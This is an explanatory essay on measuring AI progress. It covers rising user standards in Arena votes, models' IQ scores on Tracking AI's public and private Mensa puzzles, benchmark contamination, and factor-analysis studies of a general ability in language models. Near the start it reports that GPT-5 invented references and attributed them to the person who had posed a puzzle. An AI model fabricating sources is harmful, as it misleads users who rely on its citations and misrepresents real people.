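The same editor later tried GPT-5 with reasoning on a puzzle from work. The editor wrote that the answer was possibly better than GPT-4.1's would have been, but that the model had invented references and attributed them to the person who had posed the puzzle. Mistakes like that are memorable, and users don't notice the mistakes that a better model avoids. Even if a model's failure rate halves from 10 to 5 per cent, someone who makes 20 requests a month will still see about one failure a month instead of two.

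Older research on customer satisfaction, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people give more weight to quality below their expectations than to quality above them. Expectations may also rise as models improve. *UXBench* (2026) raised this possibility as an open question after finding that an AI judge generally scored newer models higher on user experience.

Chen and colleagues tested the idea with 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that had not changed during that time, and measured the share of votes for "both are bad". For the same pair, this share rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

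The share also rose on easy English prompts, so harder questions alone don't explain the increase. The same voters became harsher over time, so the increase didn't come only from harsher people joining. People who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. Yet voters didn't get worse at telling models apart. In 2024, when they picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start.

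Rising standards can hide much progress. Across all the models on Arena, including new ones, voters rejected both answers 19.4 per cent of the time in May 2023 and 20.6 per cent in August 2024, although the models had improved greatly. It is unclear from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. Arena voters also enjoy comparing chatbots, so other users' standards may have risen more slowly.

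### Was there much to notice?

Newport argued more simply in August 2025 that users saw little change because the models had changed little. In his account, GPT-3 and GPT-4 were big advances because each was much larger than the last and trained on much more text. When that approach began to yield less, companies turned to post-training, which brought narrower improvements. He compared pre-training to building a car and post-training to souping it up. The critic Gary Marcus told him that few companies seemed to find the models of 2025 much more useful than those of 2024, even though the newer models scored better on benchmarks.

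This view deserves to be taken seriously because companies can raise a benchmark score by training for the benchmark, as the Arena experiments show, and because users would notice no improvement if models had stopped improving. Goedecke admits that his own theory predicts the same impressions. To decide between the two explanations, we need evidence that doesn't depend on users' impressions or on scores that companies can train for.

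The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 are evidence of this kind, since there were no answers to train on. Newport had asked whether AI was "basically as good as it's going to be for a while", but in mathematics, at least, it improved within about a year.

Newport may still have been right about why progress looked slow in 2025. A commenter on The Obsolete Newsletter had pointed out that better models arrive one or two years after a company decides to build a larger training system, so a lull needn't mean that larger models had stopped helping. The later successes don't settle whether they had, because post-training could also have produced those successes.

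He was also right that progress can be narrow, as Epoch AI found when it tried recent models on its own staff's work. Even if a model has solved a famous problem, someone who uses it to tidy up an email can reasonably conclude that not much has changed.

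## What does an IQ test measure when an AI takes it?

IQ scores can show progress in AI to people who notice little change in their own chatbot. On one online test, GPT-4 scored about 85 in March 2024, well below the human average. Two newer models scored 151 in September 2026, a score that only about one person in 3,000 reaches. The meaning of these scores for a model depends on how test makers produce them.

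### From right answers to an IQ score

An IQ score describes where someone stands among other people. Test makers first give the test to a norm group, a large sample that represents the population. When someone else takes the test, they count the correct answers and work out what percentage of the norm group got fewer. They then find the point on a bell curve that has this percentage of people below it. The distance of that point from the average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), is *z*, and

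IQ = 100 + 15*z*.

If 977 of the 1,000 people in a norm group get fewer right answers than you do, your *z* is about 2 and your IQ is 130. If 992 of them do, your *z* is about 2.4 and your IQ is 136. When the raw scores already follow a bell curve, you can calculate *z* directly by subtracting the norm group's average from your raw score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation.

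| IQ | *z* | Share of people who score higher | Or one person in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 136 | 2.4 | 0.8% | 122 |
| 145 | 3 | 0.13% | 741 |
| 151 | 3.4 | 0.03% | 2,970 |

Very high scores are uncertain because so few people reach them. In a norm group of 1,000, only one or two people would score above 145, and probably nobody would score above 151.

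An IQ of 136 therefore means that about 0.8 per cent of people would do better on this test. A model that gets the same number of answers right under the same conditions has outscored more than 99 per cent of people on these puzzles, but it may not be able to do the other things that people with an IQ of 136 can do. Psychologists care about IQ largely because people who score well also tend to do well at school and learn new jobs quickly. They found those links by studying people, and it would take separate studies to find out whether the links hold for models.

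### How Tracking AI tests models

Many of the IQ scores in the news come from Tracking AI, a website run by the American journalist Maxim Lott. Its public test is Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, which has 35 visual puzzles of increasing difficulty and a time limit of 25 minutes. In a typical puzzle, the shapes in a grid follow a hidden rule and the test-taker has to pick the missing shape. Mensa Norway reports scores only between 85 and 145, and warns that the test is no substitute for a professional one.

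When Lott first gave such puzzles to ChatGPT-4, it sometimes reasoned correctly but misread the pictures. In *AIs ranked by IQ* (2024), he explains that he then described every puzzle in words, precisely enough for "a smart blind person" to draw it. Over two attempts, GPT-4 averaged 13 correct answers, which gives an IQ of 85. Lott scored weaker models by subtracting three points for each further wrong answer. Tracking AI also goes beyond Mensa's upper limit, giving 148 for 34 correct answers and 151 for all 35, according to 网易's *门萨智商测试被AI考爆了！151满分登顶，99.97%人类被碾压* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site NetEase. These figures all fit one formula:

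estimated IQ = 46 + 3 × number of correct answers.

A program that picks letters at random scores 63.5 on average. A person with that IQ can usually hold a conversation and recognise friends, but the program can do neither. At the top of the scale, solving one more puzzle raises the score from 148, which about one person in 1,450 exceeds, to 151, which about one in 2,970 exceeds. Tests for people have the same weakness. According to *Uncommonly Difficult IQ Tests*, one or two questions may separate a score of 145 from a score of 150.

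Tracking AI tests more than 30 models every week, some with descriptions and some with pictures, and reports each model's average over its last seven runs. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in any one run, but it can't correct for luck in the choice of puzzles. A model that can solve 86 per cent of all puzzles of this kind would usually get an IQ score between 124 and 148 on a set of 35, depending on the set.

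A puzzle in words is also a different task from a puzzle in pictures. Describing a shape as "a square rotated by 45 degrees" reveals the rotation, which may be the key to the answer and which a person looking at the picture would have to notice without help. But a long description of a simple pattern may be harder to follow than the pattern itself. Mensa's norms come from people who saw pictures, so they don't strictly apply to the verbal version.

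### The gap between the public and private tests

Anyone can find the Mensa Norway puzzles online, so they may be in the models' training data. Tracking AI therefore also uses a private test that it has kept off the internet. In April 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the private one, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. The gap was different for other models:

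| Model | Public test | Private test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 136 | 116 | 20 |
| o1 Pro, with descriptions | 122 | 107 | 15 |
| o1 Pro, with pictures | 86 | 97 | −11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 106 | 97 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 64 | 31 |

Contamination could explain most of the results in this table. GPT-4o's look the most suspicious, because its private score is about what random guessing gets on the public test. But the private test may be harder. *AI took a huge leap in IQ* reports that the private test was designed to match the Mensa test in difficulty, while CryptoSlate's later *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* calls it harder. Models may also do better on the public test because they have seen many similar puzzles, even if they have never seen these ones. People also improve with practice, without memorising the answers.

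With pictures, o1 Pro scored higher on the private test than on the public one, which counts against the idea that the private test is harder. Contamination fits these scores somewhat better, because Lott had published some of his descriptions, and a model that had memorised them would gain little from that when it had to read pictures. This is speculative, though, since Tracking AI published no margins of error and the picture scores may have been unusually noisy.

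Memorised answers can't fully explain high public scores. The Deep Dive's *OpenAI’s Latest Chatbot Aces IQ Test* reports that OpenAI's o1 got 25 of the 35 puzzles right in 2024 and kept its lead over other models on new questions. By September 2026, almost every model could solve the first ten puzzles, but only two could solve number 33. If the models had memorised an answer key, they should have done as well on number 33 as on number 1.

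Testers could separate these explanations directly by giving both tests to the same group of people. If people also scored 20 points lower on the private test, its greater difficulty would explain the gap without contamination. Testers could also change the shapes in the public puzzles but keep the rules. A model that had worked out the rules should do as well as before, while one that relied on memory should do worse.

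ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reports that several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on the private test in July 2026. They were the first models to exceed 130 on it, and the version that reads pictures did as well as the others. Claude 5 Fable came next with 130. Contamination of the public test can't explain these scores, so by then models had become very good at unfamiliar puzzles of this kind.

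The best models have since reached the maximum score on the public test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 150 in April. By late September, Claude Fable 5.1 and the version of GPT-6 Astra that reads pictures had solved all 35 puzzles in each of their last seven runs. DoNews' news summary *ClaudeFable5.1* mentions a new confidential test that supported these results. Lott predicted in 2024 that models would start to exceed 140 in 2026, which they did on the public test.

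### When the same score means different things

To compare two groups on a test, psychologists need the test to work in the same way for both. They call this condition measurement invariance. It holds if two test-takers with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to. For a single question, a common way to write this is

expected score = *τ* + *λθ*,

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *λ* is how strongly the score depends on that ability, and *τ* is the score that someone with *θ* = 0 would get. Both *τ* and *λ* must be the same in the two groups. If *τ* differs, one group finds the question easier at every level of ability. If *λ* differs, the question may separate strong from weak test-takers in one group but not in the other.

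A digit span test measures how many digits someone can repeat after hearing them once. Most people manage about seven, and those who manage more tend to do better on reasoning tests as well. A language model can copy a list of 50 digits because the list is still in its input. For models, the test's intercept *τ* (the expected score at a baseline level of general intelligence) is very high and its loading *λ* (how much the score rises with general intelligence) is close to zero, so a perfect score isn't evidence of high general intelligence. Almost any adult can count the letters in "strawberry", but a capable model may fail because it receives text as tokens, which often contain several letters, rather than as individual letters.

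Researchers can test for invariance by fitting the equation separately to people and to models and comparing the results, but this requires many test-takers of each kind. A rougher check is whether the same questions are hard for both. This is partly true of the Mensa Norway test, where the puzzles get harder for people towards the end and fewer models solve the later ones. That is modest evidence that the test works similarly for people and models, but it covers only one kind of puzzle.

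Another difficulty is that intelligence tests for people leave out questions every adult can answer, because those questions don't help to tell adults apart. An AI can therefore score high on a test and still fail such questions. In March 2023, a Finnish psychologist gave ChatGPT the verbal part of a standard intelligence test for adults, and it got a verbal IQ of 155. According to 网易, it then couldn't say what the father of Sebastian's children is called.

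### The football quotient

An imaginary "football quotient" shows how a correlation can hold in people and fail in machines. It would combine tests of dribbling, shooting and other skills into one score. The score would miss a lot, such as the special skills of goalkeepers, but it would still be a fairly good guide to who plays well. It might even help predict who would be good at basketball.

Among people, scores on a written exam about the rules of football would probably correlate with playing ability, because many people learn the rules by playing. If the correlation were 0.5, we would expect someone two standard deviations above average on the exam to be about one standard deviation above average at playing. GPT-4 would do very well on the exam but couldn't play in a match, while a trained monkey might kick a ball quite well but fail the exam.

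An exam on the rules of football predicts playing ability only in a population where the two are correlated. They are correlated in people, who have similar bodies and brains and learn many skills through the same activities. A language model can learn the rules without sharing any of this. IQ tests have the same problem when they use puzzles to estimate abilities they don't test. The correlation might also hold among robots that all learned football by playing it, but someone would have to measure it. Language models' scores on different tests may also correlate, but for different reasons than people's scores do.

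One way to avoid the problem is to make claims only about the task. *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)* proposes estimating how rare it is for a person to match the AI, then using the bell curve to convert that rarity to an IQ. About 7,000 Americans a year qualify for the AIME, a mathematics competition, out of 4.1 million people born in the same year. That is about one in 600, which corresponds to an IQ of 144. A place on the six-person US team at the International Mathematical Olympiad corresponds to an IQ of 170.

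This makes the comparison with people clear, but the result depends heavily on the task. The essay credits o1 with the first of these two levels in 2024, the same year that its 25 correct answers on the Mensa test gave it an IQ of about 121. A pocket calculator would score higher than either level on multiplication, since almost nobody can multiply ten-digit numbers in a second. Rarity also depends on who tries, and many people who could have qualified for a mathematics competition never enter one.

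### Strong with words, weak with pictures

Abdelkarim, Lu and colleagues tested 18 language models on a set of IQ tests from 1996, as the journalist Petrova (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests*. The tests had 14 sections covering verbal, numerical and visual problems. Estimated IQs ranged from 89 to 110 for models with about 7 billion parameters and from 111 to 131 for the largest models.

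The results varied much more between types of problem. GPT-4 answered 79 per cent of the verbal questions correctly but only 53 per cent of the numerical ones. The best models scored an IQ of about 125 on text questions and about 103 on visual ones. No model solved more than 20 per cent of the problems with a missing number, and none ever correctly counted the shapes hidden in an overlapping pattern.

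If verbal and visual scores correlate at 0.6 among people, about one person in ten has a gap at least as large as the 22-point gap between text and pictures. A score of zero at counting shapes is much stranger, because a person with an IQ of 125 would almost certainly get some right.

Scores also depended on how the researchers set up the model. Microsoft's Bing Chat had creative, balanced and precise modes, which used the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode reached an IQ of up to 132, the precise mode did somewhat worse, and the balanced mode came last. In another experiment, one model criticised another's answers, and the other then tried again. Small models improved after criticism from a large model, but large models did worse after criticism from a small one, because bad advice led them to abandon correct answers.

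These models are now several years old, and some of the weaknesses have shrunk. GPT-5.6 got the same score on Tracking AI's private test with and without pictures. The study is still a good example of how a respectable total score can hide complete failure on part of a test.

### A score for general intelligence

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar claim. Neither gave a definition or a test, and no test for AGI is generally accepted (AGI Society, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI*, 2026).

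*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of ...", and proposes a way to score models against that definition. The abilities it tests are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by analysing how people's scores on many different tests vary together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and many narrow abilities below those.

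Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad areas and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so that a total of 100 means AGI:

| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
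| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

This assessment improves on a puzzle test because it includes things that nearly all adults can do. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, the ability to learn new things from experience and keep them. The Mensa puzzles can't reveal that weakness. The newest model tested was GPT-5, which later models have overtaken on many tests, and even GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, which automatically selects when to reason at length. Anyone can repeat the assessment on a newer model, because the framework lists tasks to try and doesn't depend on a fixed set of questions.

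The total depends on the weights, which the researchers made equal to emphasise breadth. If knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning each counted for 20 per cent and the other six areas shared the remaining 20, GPT-5 would score 79 and GPT-4 would score 39. If the first four areas shared 20 per cent and the other six shared 80, the scores would be 46 and 21. GPT-5 scores higher either way, so the evidence of progress doesn't depend on the weights, but the measured distance to AGI does.

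A partial total is also hard to interpret, which makes the ten separate scores easier to defend than their sum. A system that could never learn anything new might still score 90. A well-educated adult who is deaf could lose most of the points for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that this person is almost a tenth less intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch because they wanted to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors. The same reasoning could apply to parts of hearing and sight, and to speed, which a company can increase by using faster chips.

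### Are human tests incompatible with AI?

In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) argues that applying the CHC theory of human intelligence to language models is a category error. Reddy tests models on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, and scores each answer by exact match and with an AI judge that gives credit if the answer contains the right idea.

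The two methods agreed poorly, with a correlation of 0.175 over 1,800 answers. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100 per cent by exact match, but the judge gave them between 25 and 62 per cent. Reddy calculates that the chance of eight models all getting 50 questions right is

(1/2⁵⁰)⁸ ≈ 10⁻¹²⁰,

and concludes that something so improbable discredits the whole approach.

The calculation assumes that every model has a 50 per cent chance of getting each question right, so the tiny probability it produces rules out guessing and little else. Eight adults who each did 50 easy sums correctly would produce the same probability, because they can add. A fault in the scoring software that marked every answer right would also produce it.

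A fault is the more likely explanation. An answer identical to the stored one must contain the right idea, so a working judge should have given the models full marks too. The paper's example also contradicts its results. In it, a model answers that the capital of France is Paris, adds some history, and scores zero under the exact-match rule. If models often answered like that, they couldn't have scored 100 per cent under it.

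The IQ scores have a similar problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest, 121.4, and Claude 3 Opus the lowest, 85, yet the judge rated Claude 3 Opus higher in all four areas. A second method gives Gemini 2.5 Flash an IQ of only 80.7. Reddy uses the standard formula, with the average and standard deviation of human scores, but doesn't give either figure, so readers can't check the conversion.

Some of the paper's concerns are reasonable. Exact-match scoring penalizes models for giving more detail than the question needs, and human memory limits don't apply to a model that can look back over its input. But a better scoring rule would fix the first problem, and the second is a reason to test for measurement invariance. Neither shows that every comparison between people and models is meaningless, because whether a person and a model each solve the same puzzle is a fact about both of them.

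### Following progress on private puzzles

Comparing two models on the same private puzzles takes fewer assumptions than comparing either with people. The best private score rose from 116 in April 2025 to 136 in July 2026. If Tracking AI kept the puzzles and the scoring the same, newer models solved more of them, whatever the right human norm is. Reading pictures also became less of an obstacle. In 2025, o1 Pro lost 10 points on the private test when it had to read pictures, while GPT-5.6 lost none.

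For this purpose, the number of correct answers is more useful than the IQ, because it doesn't change when someone revises the norms. It would also help if testers published which puzzles each model solved. A rise of seven correct answers means more if it comes from puzzles that earlier models consistently failed than if the solved puzzles vary randomly.

Testing a model that runs only on its developer's computers requires sending private puzzles there, and the developer could then train on them. Testers can check for this by keeping some puzzles in reserve and later giving them to old and new models at the same time. If a new model's lead is much smaller on the reserve puzzles than on the earlier ones, some of its earlier lead probably came from familiarity with those puzzles. When a model's parameters are public, testers can run it on their own computers without showing the puzzles to the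 developer.

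## Is there one general ability behind the scores of AI models?

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests looked different. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, because the correlations between the tests are all positive. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between two tests at about 0.45 to 0.5, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Researchers have also found the pattern in dogs, deer and orangutans.

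Spearman's explanation was general intelligence, or *g*, which everyone has to some degree. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that people now use the term in two ways. In the statistical sense, *g* is the weighted average of test scores that best summarises the differences between people. It accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores. In the causal sense, *g* is something in the mind or brain, such as fast processing, that makes a person better at every test. The evidence for the statistical *g* is very strong, but psychologists still disagree about the cause.

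Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores could correlate without a general ability. Suppose people have 1,000 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 700 of them. Any two tests will share about 490, so their scores will correlate at about 490/700 = 0.7. Another theory, mutualism, is that separate abilities help one another grow. For instance, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook.

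The reason scores correlate matters for predicting how an AI model will do on a new kind of task. If one ability affects all the scores, it should affect performance on the new task too. If the scores correlate because existing tests overlap, a high average is little help in predicting performance on a task that doesn't overlap with them.

### How principal component analysis finds a general factor

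Suppose many models take five tests, and the scores on every pair of tests have a correlation of 0.7. Principal component analysis starts by rescaling each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It then finds the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add to 1, since otherwise bigger weights would always give a bigger variance.

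The weights come from the table of correlations between the tests, *R*. A list of weights *w* is an eigenvector of *R* if multiplying it by *R* gives the same list times some number *λ*:

*Rw* = *λw*.

The number *λ* is called an eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. The first principal component is the weighted sum with the largest eigenvalue. In this example, each row of the table contains a single 1, for the test's correlation with itself, and four 0.7s. Equal weights therefore give the same result in every row, and

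*λ* = 1 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.8.

The five rescaled tests have a total variance of 5, so the first component accounts for 3.8/5, or 76 per cent. Each of the other four has an eigenvalue of 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, which is 6 per cent. With *k* tests that all correlate at *r*, the first component's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. For five tests, this gives:

| Correlation between every pair of tests | Share of the first component |
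|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.3 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.7 | 76% |
| 0.9 | 92% |

The share is therefore little more than a restatement of the average correlation. Five of Thomson's tests would also give about 76 per cent, although his example contains no general ability. A large first component shows that one number can summarise the scores well, but it does not show why.

Even unrelated tests produce a first component, and with few models it can be large by chance. Researchers check for this with parallel analysis. They shuffle each test's scores among the models, which destroys any real relationship between the tests, then recalculate the components, and repeat this thousands of times. They keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding one in, say, 95 per cent of the shuffled sets.

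Factor analysis is closely related to principal component analysis. Kearns explains that factor analysis allows for errors that affect only one test, such as confusing instructions, while principal component analysis uses its components to explain all the variation. A test's loading on a factor shows how strongly the test depends on that factor. With a single factor, the square of the loading is the share of the test's variation that the factor accounts for.

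### One factor, or several that go together

Ilić and Gignac treated language models as if they were people taking a set of mental tests. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were slightly altered copies of one another, and counting them all would have been like testing the same person repeatedly. They removed models with nearly identical results or very similar names, along with some others, which left 591.

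Scores on the 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation, according to Kearns' summary of the study. The results were very similar in two larger samples that kept more of the near-copies. Ilić and Gignac had chosen the tests to represent four abilities from the theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematics, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. Besides the general factor, they found only one narrower factor, which combined knowledge with reading and writing, whereas in people the four abilities separate.

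*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) later found an even stronger general factor with newer and harder tests. In Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models on ten benchmarks, one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation, and parallel analysis supported keeping only that one. The factor accounted for about 59 per cent of the variation on Humanity's Last Exam, which had the lowest loading (0.77), and 89 per cent on GPQA Diamond, which had the highest (0.94).

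Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, so the subject made only a modest difference. If benchmarks measured separate skills, two mathematics benchmarks should correlate much more strongly with each other than either does with a programming benchmark. However, some pairs may have had as few as five models in common, and with five models, two unrelated benchmarks have about a 12 per cent chance of a rank correlation of 0.7 or more.

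*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors rather than one in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, which is predicting text. But the factors correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning and 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, so one could also describe the scores with a general factor above the three, as psychologists do for people. The sample was only 29 models, and the statistical fit was poor by the usual standards of social science.

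In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six possible structures, using individual answers from more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. The best structure combined a general factor with a separate factor for each of six benchmarks. It predicted answers the researchers had held back with an average error of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone and 0.22 for six unrelated factors. These differences are small, but the unrelated factors were clearly worse at explaining why answers on different benchmarks correlate. So a model's results seem to reflect both something general and something particular to each benchmark.

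### How unrelated skills can rise together

Among children aged 5 to 15, those with bigger feet know more words, because older children have both bigger feet and larger vocabularies. Similarly, AI models' scores on different tests could rise together if developers improve many unrelated skills at the same time.

Suppose that translation and chess have nothing in common, but developers make their models better at both every year. Four models come out each year, one for each combination of a higher or lower score on the two tests:

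| Year | Model A: translation, chess | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 15, 15 | 15, 25 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 |
| 2023 | 45, 45 | 45, 55 | 55, 45 | 55, 55 |
| 2024 | 75, 75 | 75, 85 | 85, 75 | 85, 85 |

Within each year, the correlation is exactly zero, so a model's translation score doesn't help predict its chess score. But across all 12 models the correlation is 0.96, and the first principal component accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. Someone who ignored the dates would find an almost perfect general factor.

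Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on how long a period the models cover. Its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark will rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

To try to remove this effect, Krakauer took the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only the differences from the line. These differences show how good each model was for its date. The average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variation fell from 90 to 77 per cent. All ten correlations stayed positive.

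So release date explains some of the pattern but probably not most of it, because a model that was good at mathematics for its time also tended to be good at programming for its time. Subtracting the trend could even remove too much. If models improved over the years because a single ability grew, the trend was part of what Krakauer wanted to measure.

Shared training data could explain some of the remaining correlation between scores. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which cover history, law and programming. A developer who uses more of this text, or filters it better, may raise scores in all these subjects without giving the model a general ability to reason. If the text contains benchmark questions, this contamination could also raise many scores at once. Companies also differ in money and staff, and a company with more of both can work on more benchmarks. None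 of these explanations requires a single general ability, and the correlations alone can't rule them out.

### Is the general factor just model size?

Bigger models tend to do better on most tests, so a general factor might simply reflect size. Kearns tested this with 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, such as counting objects, spotting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72 per cent of the variation that all the factors explained together, and it correlated with the number of parameters.

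Kearns then built a model in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores. In simplified form, for a language model with *n* parameters:

ability = *w* × log *n* + the model's own deviation,

task score = loadings × abilities + error.

The number *w* measures how much an ability grows with model size. Kearns also rescaled the scores with a logistic curve, because scores rise slowly near the guessing level, faster in the middle, and slowly again near the top. In the new analysis, no single factor dominated. The three largest made up 41, 36 and 14 per cent, and Kearns concluded that the general factor found by Ilić and Gignac was "best explained as a proxy for model scale".

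Kearns' own figures suggest that the dominant factor disappeared because Kearns rescaled the scores, rather than because the analysis included model size. An analysis with the rescaled scores but without model size gave almost the same split (41, 37 and 14 per cent), so adding size made hardly any further difference. The three new factors may also correlate with one another, as those of Burnell and colleagues do, in which case a general factor could still underlie them.

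In a simpler and more informative calculation in the same thesis, Kearns predicted each score from model size alone and correlated what was left over. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. Size clearly explains part of the correlation, but the correlations that remain are about as strong as those among people's scores on mental tests, which first led psychologists to propose *g*. Parameter count is also an incomplete measure of scale, since a small model trained on a great deal of text can beat a larger one trained on less.

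Kearns also tested how well the new factors predicted scores on a task left out of the analysis. They did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, with an average squared error of 1.16 against 1.47. But the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.64), so it doesn't show that several factors predict better than one dominant component.

The three factors may partly reflect differences in task difficulty. The first covers simple tasks like counting and starts to rise in fairly small models. The second includes logical deduction and sarcasm. The third includes tracking shuffled objects and appears mostly in the largest models. A single ability could produce separate factors if each group of tasks required more of it than the last, because easy tasks separate weak models from average ones, while hard tasks separate average models from strong ones.

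Hardy and colleagues studied the same leaderboard but found a general factor closely tied to size. The effect of size was more consistent across different kinds of model and different contributors for the general factor (0.97, where 1 means perfectly consistent) than for ordinary benchmark scores (0.53). They also caution that many entries are altered or merged versions of a few original models. Thousands of entries therefore provide much less independent evidence than thousands of separately trained models would.

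Even if size explained the whole general factor, the factor might still be a real ability. Cars with bigger engines tend to accelerate faster and pull heavier trailers. Engine size explains the correlation, but it does so by giving the car more power, which is a real property that affects both tasks. Similarly, extra parameters could give a model one general ability that helps with every test. They could instead give it room for thousands of unrelated facts and skills, as in the theory by Michaud and colleagues that models learn in separate pieces. Statistically controlling for size can't distinguish these cases.

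### Did the general factor weaken after 2024?

If developers once followed the same recipe and now specialise, the correlations between tests should fall. Krakauer argues that this has happened. The evidence comes from four benchmarks: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K and MATH for mathematics, and HumanEval for programming. Krakauer divided models into four periods and did a separate principal component analysis for each:

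| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

In Krakauer's account, companies at first mostly built larger versions of similar models, so the models' scores rose together. The companies then began to specialise in reasoning, programming and tool use. In the last period, the second component reached about 35 per cent and seemed to separate models that reason at length from models that mainly recall what they learned in training.

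This history is plausible, but the share fell from 92 per cent among eight models to 64 per cent among only four. When Krakauer shuffled the eight models' scores so that any relationship was accidental, the first component exceeded 61 per cent in one out of 20 cases. Chance can produce a share that large more often with four models, so the 64 per cent is compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one or none. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test, and no analysis in the paper confirmed a second component.

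A comparison on five benchmarks is slightly better, because each period is short and the general improvement over time has less effect. The first component's share of the variance fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third, with seven models in each. But seven models are very few, and one unusual model could account for much of the change.

Saturation could also weaken the correlations. If all the best models score between 90 and 95 per cent on MMLU, their ranking may depend on mistakes in the answer key and small differences in prompts. It will then match their ranking on other tests less closely, even if the same general ability still drives both. Researchers would need more models from each period, and tests hard enough for all of them, to tell specialisation from saturation.

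Krakauer removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a further sign of specialisation, in which models gain one ability partly at the expense of another. But removing the component makes negative correlations almost inevitable. What is left shows how far each score lies above or below the model's own general level, and if some scores are above it, others must be below. In the example of five tests that all correlate at 0.7, every remaining correlation is exactly −0.25, although the example includes no trade-off between abilities.

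Some pairs of benchmarks correlated less strongly. MATH and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.59, although both require difficult reasoning, and GSM8K and HumanEval correlated at 0.53. Pairs like these suggest that models differ in more than their general level, though 19 models are too few to establish this.

### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for such differences in a larger set of benchmarks. The essay uses data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 39 benchmarks when the essay appeared. The first component accounted for about half the variation, less than in the other studies, which used fewer benchmarks and different models. It gave all the benchmarks positive weights of similar size.

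In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest looked like noise. Models scored high on the second component if they were good at tasks that take many actions, such as office work on a computer or building a factory in the video game Factorio, but relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The author couldn't see what linked these strengths and weaknesses until a colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Opus 4 and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5.

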